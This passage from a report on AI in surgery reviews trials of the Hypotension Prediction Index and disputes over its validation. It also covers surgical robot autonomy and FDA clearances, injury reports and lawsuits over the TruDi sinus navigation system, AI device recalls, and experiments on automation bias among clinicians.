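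A larger trial in the same year, by Maheshwari and colleagues, found no reduction in low blood pressure among 214 patients. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* reports that they suggested anaesthetists hadn't followed the alarms, either because the warning was short, because the treatment rules were complicated, or because they ignored it. Most later trials did find a reduction, including one from 2021 (*The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*), one from 2025 in face, mouth and throat surgery (*Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*), and one from 2026 in caesarean sections (*The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*).

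| Operations | Patients | Low pressure with the index | Low pressure with standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned non-cardiac surgery (HYPE, 2020) | 60 | 0.10 mmHg | 0.44 mmHg |
| Higher-risk non-cardiac surgery (Maheshwari, 2020) | 214 | No reduction found | |
| Higher-risk non-cardiac surgery (2021) | 99 | 0.16 mmHg | 0.50 mmHg |
| Lung surgery (Habicher) | 150 | Fewer episodes, shorter in total | |
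| Face, mouth and throat surgery (2025) | 75, in three groups | 7 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Caesarean section (2026) | 96 | 0.24 mmHg | 1.67 mmHg |

The caesarean trial also found less nausea and vomiting, which matters to patients in itself. But its control group had ordinary non-invasive monitoring, normally an arm cuff that takes a reading every few minutes, so some of the benefit may have come from measuring blood pressure continuously rather than from predicting it.

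Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, pooled trials in major abdominal surgery. In seven trials with 617 patients, using the index cut the time spent at low blood pressure by about 20 minutes (95% confidence interval 8 to 33). They rated this evidence at high risk of bias because the anaesthetists knew which patients had the index. Anaesthetists may treat low blood pressure more eagerly when they know researchers are measuring how long it lasts. Even so, the index and its treatment rules probably do reduce low blood pressure when anaesthetists respond to the index.

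### No fewer complications

The largest of these trials, HYT, counted complications instead (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*). It compared care guided by the index with each hospital's usual care in 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. The patients' average age was about 71, and most had cancer operations. Staff who didn't know which group a patient was in assessed the complications.

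| | With the index (459 patients) | Usual care (458 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Median hospital stay | 6 days | 6 days |
| Death within 30 days | 5 patients | 4 patients |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The index did change treatment. In its group, 89% of patients received drugs to support blood pressure or the heart, compared with 77% under usual care.

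HYT is weaker evidence against a large benefit than its size suggests. The team planned it to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, but only 7% of the usual-care group had kidney injury, so the trial had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a halving. The confidence interval runs from a 46% reduction to a 49% increase. The team also didn't record blood pressure during the operations or how closely anaesthetists followed the rules, so HYT can't show whether the index failed to prevent low blood pressure or prevented it without helping patients.

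The pooled analysis adds little on this point because 917 of its 1,310 patients came from HYT. It found no significant difference in kidney injury, complications or deaths. In Habicher's lung trial, which did find less low blood pressure with the index, kidney injury occurred in 6.7% of patients with the index and 4.2% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

These results are most likely because low blood pressure is partly a sign of other problems and only partly a cause of harm. Frail patients and patients who bleed have more low blood pressure and more complications, so the two occur together even if raising the pressure does little good. ReachMD's *Higher Intraoperative Blood Pressure Targets Do Not Improve Outcomes* (2026) summarises 15 randomised trials in 15,603 patients, in which aiming for a higher pressure didn't reduce kidney or heart injury. Patients may have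 had less delirium (confusion after surgery), but the evidence wasn't firm. If higher targets don't protect the kidneys, an alarm that helps anaesthetists meet a target probably won't either.

However, Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues point to INPRESS, a 2017 trial in which tailoring the pressure to each patient reduced organ damage after surgery. A single threshold of 65 mmHg may therefore be the wrong goal, and if so, better predictions of when patients will fall below it would be of limited use. *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology*, a 2025 review, suggests that the index may improve clinical outcomes as well as blood pressure, but that looks too optimistic given the HYT results.

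### Whether the index predicts better than blood pressure alone

In the developers' first tests, the index predicted 92% of episodes of low blood pressure five minutes ahead and correctly identified 92% of normal periods, according to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, argued that these high figures were partly due to how the developers had chosen their examples.

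The developers trained the index on two sets of readings. The "low pressure is coming" set contained readings taken 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode, whatever the pressure was at that moment. The "no low pressure" set contained readings from the midpoint of 30-minute stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. Readings from a patient whose pressure stayed at 70 mmHg for an hour without falling further were in neither set.

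Every reading below 75 mmHg in the data therefore came from a patient who was about to have low pressure. An algorithm could get all of those right from the current pressure alone, so the training data did little to make it learn subtler patterns in the wave. The test data had the same gap, so an algorithm that used this shortcut would also score well in testing. Enevoldsen and Vistisen showed with simulated data that this kind of selection makes blood pressure alone look like a far better predictor than it is. They couldn't inspect the index because its formula is secret.

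The developers replied in 2024. Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, took 2,022 patients, went through their readings in order and checked whether low pressure followed each one. Five of the 14 authors worked for Edwards. They compared predictions by C-statistic:

| Minutes ahead | Index, original method | Index, new method | Current mean pressure, new method |
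|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues conclude that the index is still a good predictor, and the table supports them, because the selective data inflated its score only a little. But the table also supports the more damaging criticism, because current blood pressure, which every such monitor already displays, predicted low pressure at least as well as the index did.

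Independent results agree. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 100 patients in which the rank correlation between the index and current blood pressure had an absolute value of 0.99, so sorting patients by one almost sorted them by the other. In that study, *Hypotension prediction index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (2024), low blood pressure followed 31.9% of the index's alarms and 32.9% of alarms set to sound at 72 mmHg. The paper concludes that a plain alarm at 72 or 73 mmHg could replace the algorithm.

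The best case for the index is that its monitor messages predict low pressure more reliably than plain alarms, though most of this advantage seems to come from a 40-second wait. The messages appear only when the score stays at 85 or above for that long. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, found in 91 patients that low pressure followed 56% of these messages, compared with 20% to 32% of plain alarms set between 70 and 75 mmHg. When they made the plain alarm wait as long, the differences largely disappeared. The messages gave an average of 2.6 minutes' warning, which is probably enough to inject a drug but far less than the 15 minutes in the developers' tests.

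Anaesthetists treat false alarms, so patients may receive fluid or drugs they don't need. In the 2021 trial, patients monitored with the index also had more high blood pressure. Michard and colleagues estimate that a third to two-thirds of the index's alerts are false. The share is hard to measure because an alarm that leads to successful treatment looks false afterwards.

This is consistent with the trials that found less low blood pressure, because they tested a package of continuous monitoring, an early alarm and treatment rules, which can work even if the AI adds nothing. To isolate the AI's contribution, a trial would have to give both groups the same monitor and rules, but use the index for alarms in one group and a plain 72 mmHg alarm in the other. Michard and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that such studies were under way.

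### Automatic drug control

In closed-loop anaesthesia, a controller reads a measurement such as blood pressure and automatically adjusts the drug pump while the anaesthetist watches. This supervised autonomy may be a natural next step for prediction software. Maxime Cannesson, one of Davies's co-authors, owns patents, licensed by Edwards, on closed-loop control of the circulation.

A closed loop would solve the problem of ignored alarms, which Maheshwari's team suspected, because the pump would respond automatically. But anaesthetists are sometimes right to ignore an alarm. If a pump treated every alert from the index, a third or more of its treatments could go to patients whose pressure was not about to fall too low. The anaesthetist also knows things the pressure wave can't show, such as that the surgeon is about to release a clamp.

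Trials of closed loops can easily measure how long a patient stays within a target range. A machine may well keep patients in range for longer than a person can, because it can make small adjustments every few seconds without getting tired. That would be good evidence of better control, but after HYT it would be a mistake to assume that better control of blood pressure means fewer complications.

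### Tumour removal and surgical video

AI that guides tumour removal has reached patients, mostly in small studies. Leszczyńska, Obuchowicz and colleagues (2025), in *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence into Robotic Cancer Surgery*, reviewed 14 studies from 2024 and 2025. Eight looked back at existing records and six enrolled patients as they went along. Those concerned with the operation itself include:

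- **Kidney tumours.** Two teams laid a three-dimensional model of the patient's kidney over the surgeon's view, with AI keeping the two aligned. One of the studies had 20 patients. The review credits the approach with more precise removal and less time without blood flow to the kidney.
- **Telling cancer from healthy tissue.** The EX-MACHYNA trial tested this in 169 patients, using a camera that records many more colours than the eye can see. The review reports high diagnostic accuracy.
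- **Cancer at the cut edge.** During prostate removal, AI read microscope-like images of the tissue's edge. Its accuracy was comparable to standard pathology, and the answer came much sooner.
- **Finding the ureters.** In 17 patients having their bladder removed, software highlighted the tubes that carry urine from the kidneys, so that the surgeon could avoid them.

Leszczyńska and colleagues conclude that AI "significantly supports" robotic cancer surgery. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the findings mostly concern perception and process. An accurate reading of the cut edge helps only if the surgeon then removes the remaining cancer and the patient is better off. A randomised trial could measure how many patients still had cancer at the edge after surgery. If AI halved that share from 20% to 10%, the trial would need only about 390 patients.

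The surgical video experiments described earlier used recordings and did not measure patient outcomes. In 2026, Mascagni and colleagues still described the field's work as "proof-of-concept."

A trial of video guidance in patients would also have to account for differences between surgeons, which can be larger than the effect of the software. Mascagni and colleagues describe how COLOR III, a trial of two ways of removing rectal cancer, addressed this by requiring surgeons to submit unedited videos and reach a minimum score before taking part. The same rule would make an AI trial more precise, but it would also exclude the weaker surgeons, who probably have the most to gain from guidance.

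### How many operations a trial needs

Rare complications are a much bigger obstacle. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the complication rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall in major bile duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.15%, the part in square brackets is about 0.00449 and the squared difference is 0.00000225. Their ratio is about 1,995, and multiplying it by 7.84 gives the earlier figure of roughly 15,600 patients per group, or 31,300 in all.

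| Change the trial should detect | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| Surgeons reach the critical view of safety in 24% of operations instead of 12% | 310 |
| Kidney injury falls from 10% to 5%, as HYT assumed | 860 |
| Major bile duct injury falls from 0.3% to 0.15% | 31,300 |
| Major bile duct injury falls from 0.15% to 0.075% | 62,600 |
| Major bile duct injury falls from 0.3% to 0.225% | 146,000 |

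HYT aimed to enroll 958 patients, which allowed for a tenth of them dropping out. A trial of that size would be almost useless for studying bile duct injuries. With 458 patients in the control group, researchers would expect one or two major injuries and have a one-in-four chance of seeing none. The trial would usually find no significant difference in injuries, whether the software halved or doubled them.

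A trial of 31,300 patients is possible, since it would need about 4% of the gallbladder removals that American surgeons perform in a year. But HYT recruited fewer than 60 patients a month across 28 hospitals, and at that pace recruitment would take about 45 years. The trial would have to involve hundreds of hospitals and collect data through routine records. Randomising whole hospitals instead of patients would make the trial simpler, because surgeons wouldn't have to switch the software on and off between cases, but it would also require more patients, since those treated by the same surgeons tend to have similar results.

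The software could be out of date before even a fast trial ended. Researchers could let the developer update it during the trial under rules agreed beforehand, and the result would then apply to a way of operating with AI guidance rather than to one version of a program. Without a trial on this scale, the argument that AI prevents bile duct injuries has to rely on measures such as the critical view. The link between the critical view and these injuries is more plausible than the one between blood pressure and kidney injury, because cutting the wrong duct directly causes the harm, but no trial has tested either link.

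## AI devices already in operating rooms and the injuries reported

Hospitals can use AI without waiting for large trials. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows most surgical robots onto the market after accepting that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which makers can often show with bench tests alone. Most of the cleared robots that act by themselves contain no AI, according to their FDA filings. By contrast, an AI navigation system for sinus surgery that has drawn many injury reports leaves every movement to the surgeon.

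### Robots cleared in the United States

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots with FDA clearances between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 of them (86%) at Level 1, where the surgeon steers throughout, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. The seven above Level 1 are:

| Robot | Level | What it does by itself | Machine learning in its FDA filing |
|---|---|---|---|
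| TSolution One | 3 | Plans a knee or hip operation around the patient's anatomy, then mills the bone | No |
| Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | Proposes where to take prostate samples, then positions the needle guide | No |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Tracks hair follicles and harvests them for transplant | No, though its maker advertises it |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following an approved map | No |
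| TMINI | 2 | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movements during knee surgery | No |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes preset movements that help steer instruments through blood vessels | No |
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera and labels structures during keyhole surgery | Yes |

Most of this autonomy comes from ordinary control software, which measures the tool's position and corrects it, rather than from machine learning. Only two FDA filings for the 49 robots mentioned machine learning. Three other makers advertised it on their websites but left it out of their FDA summaries.

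Nineteen of the 49 robots had clinical test data, including all three at Level 3 but only 13 of the 42 at Level 1. It is reassuring that the most autonomous robots had some testing in patients, but this does not necessarily show that they benefit patients.

The count is three years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it. Petrella and Rizzo still relied on it in January 2026. They describe Level 3 robots as capable of tasks such as suturing, but the three on Lee and colleagues' list do not suture.

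*Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci surgical robot, announced European clearance for instruments that let surgeons feel pushing and pulling forces. The surgeon still does all the steering.

Other machines also carry out plans that a person has approved. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes dental robots that drill the jaw for an implant while the dentist watches, and places them at Level 2. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article, adds lasers that reshape the front of the eye and machines that aim a planned dose of radiation at a target in the brain. It puts the eye lasers and robots that mill bone at Level 4, but Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling robots at Level 3.

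The arrangement is much the same in all these cases. Level 4 on Yang and colleagues' scale seems too high for it, because a laser that follows a surgeon's settings makes no medical decisions.

### Why bone is easier than soft tissue

These machines can follow a plan because their target keeps its shape, or nearly so. For bone, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. A CT scan produces a three-dimensional model of the bone.
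2. The surgeon approves a plan drawn on that model.
3. In the operating room, the team matches points on the patient to the same points on the model. This step is called registration.
4. A tracker follows any movement of the bone, and the software moves the plan with it.

Registration works because a rigid object can only turn and shift. The software needs one equation:

position in the patient = R × position in the scan + t

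Here R is a rotation, described by three angles, and t is a shift, described by three distances. From those six numbers, the software can calculate where every point of the bone is, including points nobody can see.

A gallbladder deforms during surgery, so six numbers for position and orientation aren't enough to describe it. When the surgeon lifts it, its neck, the ducts and the edge of the liver all move by different amounts, and each cut changes the shape again. A robot working on soft tissue has to keep tracking the tissue and revising its plan, whereas a bone-milling robot does nearly all its planning before it cuts. Success with bone is therefore weak evidence that machines can plan soft-tissue surgery in real time, but it does show that regulators will allow a machine to cut when a surgeon can check the whole plan beforehand.

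Even when the anatomy is rigid, a one-degree registration error will make a point 10 cm from the centre of rotation appear about 1.7 mm from its true position. The image will look as sharp as ever, so the surgeon may not notice.

### The TruDi navigation system

The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the skull, close to the eyes and brain. The deepest, the sphenoid sinus, lies beside the carotid arteries, which supply the brain, and the bone between them can be less than a millimetre thick. Surgeons work through the nostrils and often use a navigation system to track their position.

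TruDi, sold by the American company Acclarent, is one such system. A pad creates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the software calculates the tip's position from that current. The team registers the patient's face to a CT or MR scan, and a tracker on the forehead corrects for head movement. A screen shows the tip as an icon on the scan, updated ten times a second.

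In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI software that uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy, then calculates "the shortest, valid path" between two points the surgeon chooses. The AI therefore helps with perception and route planning, while the surgeon performs every action.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that in TruDi's roughly three years on the market without AI, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After AI was added, the FDA received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. One patient leaked the fluid that surrounds the brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull,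 and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports rose from about three a year to about 25. The increase is far too large to be due to chance, but it could reflect more operations with TruDi, more willingness to report problems, a worse device, or a mixture of these.

Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had shown surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. TruDi locates the instrument's tip by magnetic tracking and registration, as it did before the AI was added, while the AI features Acclarent described work on the scan. A poor registration or a slipped forehead tracker could therefore misplace the instrument's icon without any fault in the AI. But the AI could still have contributed, for instance by mislabelling anatomy or drawing a path too close to an artery, and the software update that added it could have introduced other faults.

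The FDA cleared version 3 of TruDi in July 2023 as equivalent to version 2, which it had cleared in January 2020. The public summary lists a three-dimensional display of the path to the target as a new software feature and doesn't mention machine learning. It states that clinical data were unnecessary. In a simulated operation, the system's average error was 1.2 mm, within its specification of 2 mm RMS.

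Root mean square (RMS) error is the square root of the average squared error, so individual errors can be larger than the RMS figure. If errors followed a bell curve and were equally likely in every direction, a system that just met the specification would be more than 3.2 mm off about one time in 20. An error that large could matter a good deal near the carotid artery. The tests measured how accurately TruDi located an instrument, not how well its software identified anatomy.

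### Two strokes and two lawsuits

Both stroke patients had a sinuplasty in Texas. In this procedure, the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Erin Ralph had hers on 23 June 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). She alleges in her suit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery. A clot formed and she had a stroke. Doctors then removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had hers on 19 May 2023. She alleges in her suit that a carotid artery "blew" and that she had a stroke the same day.

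The same surgeon performed both operations. He had been a consultant to Acclarent since 2014, and the company paid him more than $550,000 through 2024, at least $135,000 of it for work related to TruDi. His lawyer told Reuters that he couldn't comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Two strokes among one surgeon's patients are weaker evidence against a device than two among different surgeons' patients, because the cases may share other causes. But his work for the company makes unfamiliarity with TruDi an unlikely explanation.

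Before suing, Ralph tried to find out whether the surgeon, the people monitoring her nerves during the operation or the device was to blame. Her lawyer told a trial court that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The lawyer also said the nerve monitoring had seemed to work properly and a voluntary recall had come with little explanation. The trial court ordered Acclarent to give evidence. An appeals court overturned that order in June 2024 because Ralph hadn't shown that the benefit outweighed the burden on the company (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). It did not decide whether TruDi was defective.

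Fernihough's suit is more specific about the AI. It alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", that the surgeon warned the company about unresolved problems, and that Acclarent set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't establish whether the surgeon gave that warning, and a court order keeps the supporting evidence from the public.

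The meaning of the 80% figure depends on what Acclarent was measuring. If the software could put an artery in the wrong place in one patient in five, setting that target was reckless. If 80% was the overlap between the software's outline of a structure and an expert's, it would be respectable. In the stomach surgery experiment, outlines with overlaps of 66% and 28% still helped surgeons.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi, its AI and any alleged injury. It also said the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Integra is right that a single report can't prove more than that. But the lack of evidence is less reassuring because no one has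 published an investigation that could have found a causal connection.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the AI contributed to either stroke. In January 2025, Ralph's lawyers asked the Dallas County court to order the surgeon, who is not a defendant, to hand over evidence. Both suits were still open when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026. The AI Incident Database's entry on Fernihough's case, *Incident 1528* (2026), was created that June and lists no judgment or settlement.

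### Reports and recalls across all AI devices

Reuters also found that between 2021 and October 2025, the FDA received at least 1,401 reports about devices on its list of 1,357 products that use AI. At least 115 of those reports, or 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming.

That 8% doesn't measure the share of problems that AI caused. Some software faults, such as a frozen screen, have nothing to do with machine learning, while a nurse who reports a wrong reading may have no way of knowing that an algorithm was responsible. The FDA compiled the list by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and doesn't consider it complete. The list also covers all of medicine, so the count includes many devices that are never used in an operating room.

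In at least 16 reports, the AI in Medtronic's heart monitors allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to how data were displayed and some to "user confusion", but declined to explain each case fully. The reports alone don't establish that the AI failed 16 times, but the true number could be higher than one because Medtronic has an interest in a low count.

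Recalls are somewhat firmer evidence, because a company or the FDA has concluded that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. MedTech Dive reported that the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. The study counted recalls in several ways, and the broadest would count a single fault several times if it affected several devices.

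About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which Reuters reports is roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Part of the difference may be because AI devices are newer. A device on sale for 18 months can't yet have been recalled in its fifth year, so early recalls make up a larger share of the total.

The study also found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This is a good reason for more testing in patients, but it doesn't prove that testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run trials may also build better devices.

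The FDA may now be less able to catch these problems before devices reach hospitals. Current and former staff told Reuters that a unit central to assessing medical AI lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025. A government spokesman said the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other device and is still recruiting.

### What injury reports leave out

The biggest gap in the FDA reports is that they don't include the number of operations, so nobody can tell whether surgeons injure patients more often with TruDi than with another navigation system or with none. Ten injuries would be a rate of 1% in 1,000 operations but 0.01% in 100,000. If the yearly number of TruDi operations grew about ninefold after 2021, the rate of reports per operation didn't change.

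The reports are also an unreliable count of injuries. The FDA sometimes receives several for one incident, while some injuries go unreported. A surgeon who believes an injury was their own mistake has little reason to file a report about the device, even if its display was misleading. The reports also often lack detail, and the FDA removes trade secrets from them.

A report also can't establish cause. Patients suffered injuries in sinus surgery long before AI, and some injuries would happen even with a perfect navigation system. To find out what went wrong in a particular case, investigators would need to compare the actual site of the injury with the scan, the software's labels, the planned path and a record of where TruDi showed the instrument at each moment. Researchers would need to compare injury rates in similar patients with the AI features on and off to determine whether the AI raised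 the overall risk.

Much of this would cost less than a trial. Integra should know roughly how many systems are in use, and hospitals know how many sinus operations they perform. Publishing those numbers would show whether reports rose mostly because use rose, though it wouldn't settle what caused the injuries.

### A surgeon in control with the wrong information

Even with these gaps, the reports describe a plausible way for AI to injure a patient without controlling the instrument. The surgeon holds the instrument, decides where it goes and can stop, but will not know to stop if the screen shows the tip a safe distance from the carotid artery when it is actually touching the artery's wall. It is the same kind of mistake as cutting the wrong bile duct, except that here the surgeon's false picture of the anatomy may come from a machine.

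This is a problem for rules that treat the surgeon's control as the main safeguard. Lee and colleagues note that the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, to stress that the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments and is responsible for safety. They also point out that risk depends on the procedure as well as the level of autonomy. A robot that harvests hair follicles by itself has Level 3 autonomy, but its mistakes would usually do far less harm than a wrong position shown on a sinus surgeon's screen.

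Surgeons can partly guard against display errors by checking the screen against something independent of it. A sinus surgeon can touch a landmark visible through the endoscope and see whether the icon on the screen lands on the same spot. That would catch a large registration error, but a small rotation could go unnoticed near the front of the nose and still matter deeper in, close to the artery. Researchers have studied in experiments whether surgeons keep checking a display that is usually right.

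Touching a landmark also tests only the instrument's position. If the AI has mislabelled a structure on the scan, the icon can be in the right place while the suggested path is dangerous. To catch that error, the surgeon has to look at the original scan as well as the software's version. Version 3 of TruDi lets the surgeon edit the labels by hand, but only after noticing that one is wrong.

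## Experiments on clinicians who supervise or rely on AI

A surgeon can correct a wrong label or stop a robot only after noticing that something is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes surgeons less likely to notice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may overlook the signs of an error or assume that the system's judgement is better than their own. The best medical experiments on automation bias come from radiology and general hospital care, while those on surgical tasks are few and small.

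### Clinicians given wrong advice

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

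These figures overstate the harm because they compare the effects of right and wrong advice. The radiologists didn't grade the test mammograms without advice, so part of the gap is the help they got from correct suggestions. The error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The result isn't necessarily too pessimistic, though, since people who rarely see a system fail may check it even less.

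In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians' decisions with and without AI. They gave 259 American clinicians written cases of hospital patients with sudden breathing failure and asked them whether to give antibiotics, drugs to remove fluid, steroids or some combination. When the AI's prediction was wrong, the clinicians' treatment decisions were right 50% of the time, compared with 62% without AI. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among doctors, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

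AI can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases chosen to include many AI errors. When they used the AI, they caught far fewer of the cancers it had missed than when they read without it. Similarly, a surgeon might look less carefully for a second duct if software outlined only the first.

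| Clinicians and task | Compared with | Accuracy in that condition | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | Correct advice | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Screening readers, cancers the AI missed | No AI | 71% found | 39% found |
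| Hospital clinicians, treatment for breathing failure | No AI | 62% | 50% |

Experience helped in the mammography experiment, but it didn't come close to removing the problem. Human advice can cause the same problem. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

Clinicians also reject good advice from AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, human second readers missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the AI had correctly flagged. Teaching clinicians to distrust AI would probably make them less likely to follow bad advice but more likely to reject good advice.

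### Surgical tasks

The experiment closest to a surgical supervisor's job tested registration, the matching of a patient to a scan, which someone has to judge good enough before a surgeon drills into bone. Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, trained an AI to check this match on X-rays and CT scans of cadaver pelvises, counting it as good if the average error was below 2 mm. Five engineers then made the same check, since hospitals may give it to technical staff. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the AI's verdict. The AI alone was right 76% of the time.

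When the AI was wrong, the engineers often failed to overrule it. The AI also made the more dangerous mistake more often, accepting a bad match in 19% of all cases and rejecting a good one in 5%. About 45% of the matches it accepted were bad, so an engineer who treated its approval as final would often have let the surgeon drill with the instruments shown in the wrong place.

The overall scores are less impressive than they look because about 72% of the matches were bad, so rejecting every match would have scored about 72%. Each engineer judged only 12 matches per condition, so the ranking of the conditions is also uncertain. The study does provide fairly good evidence that adding a person to an imperfect checker doesn't necessarily make the check reliable.

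In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched recordings of real bowel operations and tried to spot injuries, with or without an AI overlay. On one video, the overlay raised recognition by 6.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 7.4 points to a gain of 20.8. Surgeons without a certificate in keyhole surgery did better with the overlay, while certified surgeons did worse, recognising the injury 70.4% of the time with it and 84.6% without. The drop among certified surgeons could easily be chance, but it is worth following up because an overlay might distract experts who already know where to look.

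*Use of Endoscopic Images in the Prediction of Submucosal Invasion*, a 2021 study of stomach tumours, tested how clinicians responded to a deliberately faulty AI model. The model misled a trainee and a general physician but not an expert endoscopist. The study had only one person at each level and found no statistically significant effect, so the evidence is barely more than anecdotal.

No published experiment seems to have shown surgeons a deliberately wrong overlay during a dissection. Cosma and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong overlay may convince the surgeon of a false picture of the anatomy. Researchers could test this with the line-drawing task from the stomach surgery experiment, by shifting the outline of the pancreas in some clips and counting how many surgeons then draw an unsafe incision.

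### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, even though they could in principle catch each other's mistakes. According to MIT Sloan, where the research was done, combinations were most promising when people working alone outperformed the AI and when the task was to create something, such as a text.

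When an AI is more accurate than the clinician supervising it, overruling it can lower accuracy. Suppose a clinician is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 44% of cases, and the AI is right in about 73% of those disagreements. A clinician who always defers to the AI is right 80% of the time, while one who overrules it in a random half of the disagreements is right 70% of the time. To beat the AI, the clinician has to recognize its errors well enough to pick the right side in more than about 73% of disagreements.

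The task is easier if the clinician is better than the AI. The clinician already scores 80% by keeping their own answer, and will score higher by changing it only when the AI points out something they can confirm.

The experiments in this 2024 analysis used older AI, and medical results since then have been more varied. The registration study fits the pattern, since the AI did better alone than with an engineer. So does a trial by Goh and colleagues, described in Sánchez's review, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) summarises a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight, and its help did not improve their average performance even though the AI was better than most of them.

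*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial, had more encouraging results. Clinicians used a chatbot customised for collaboration, which showed them how its reasoning compared with theirs. They scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than clinicians who used ordinary reference material. The contrast with the GPT-4 trial suggests that how clinicians work with the AI matters, though the trials also differed in other ways.

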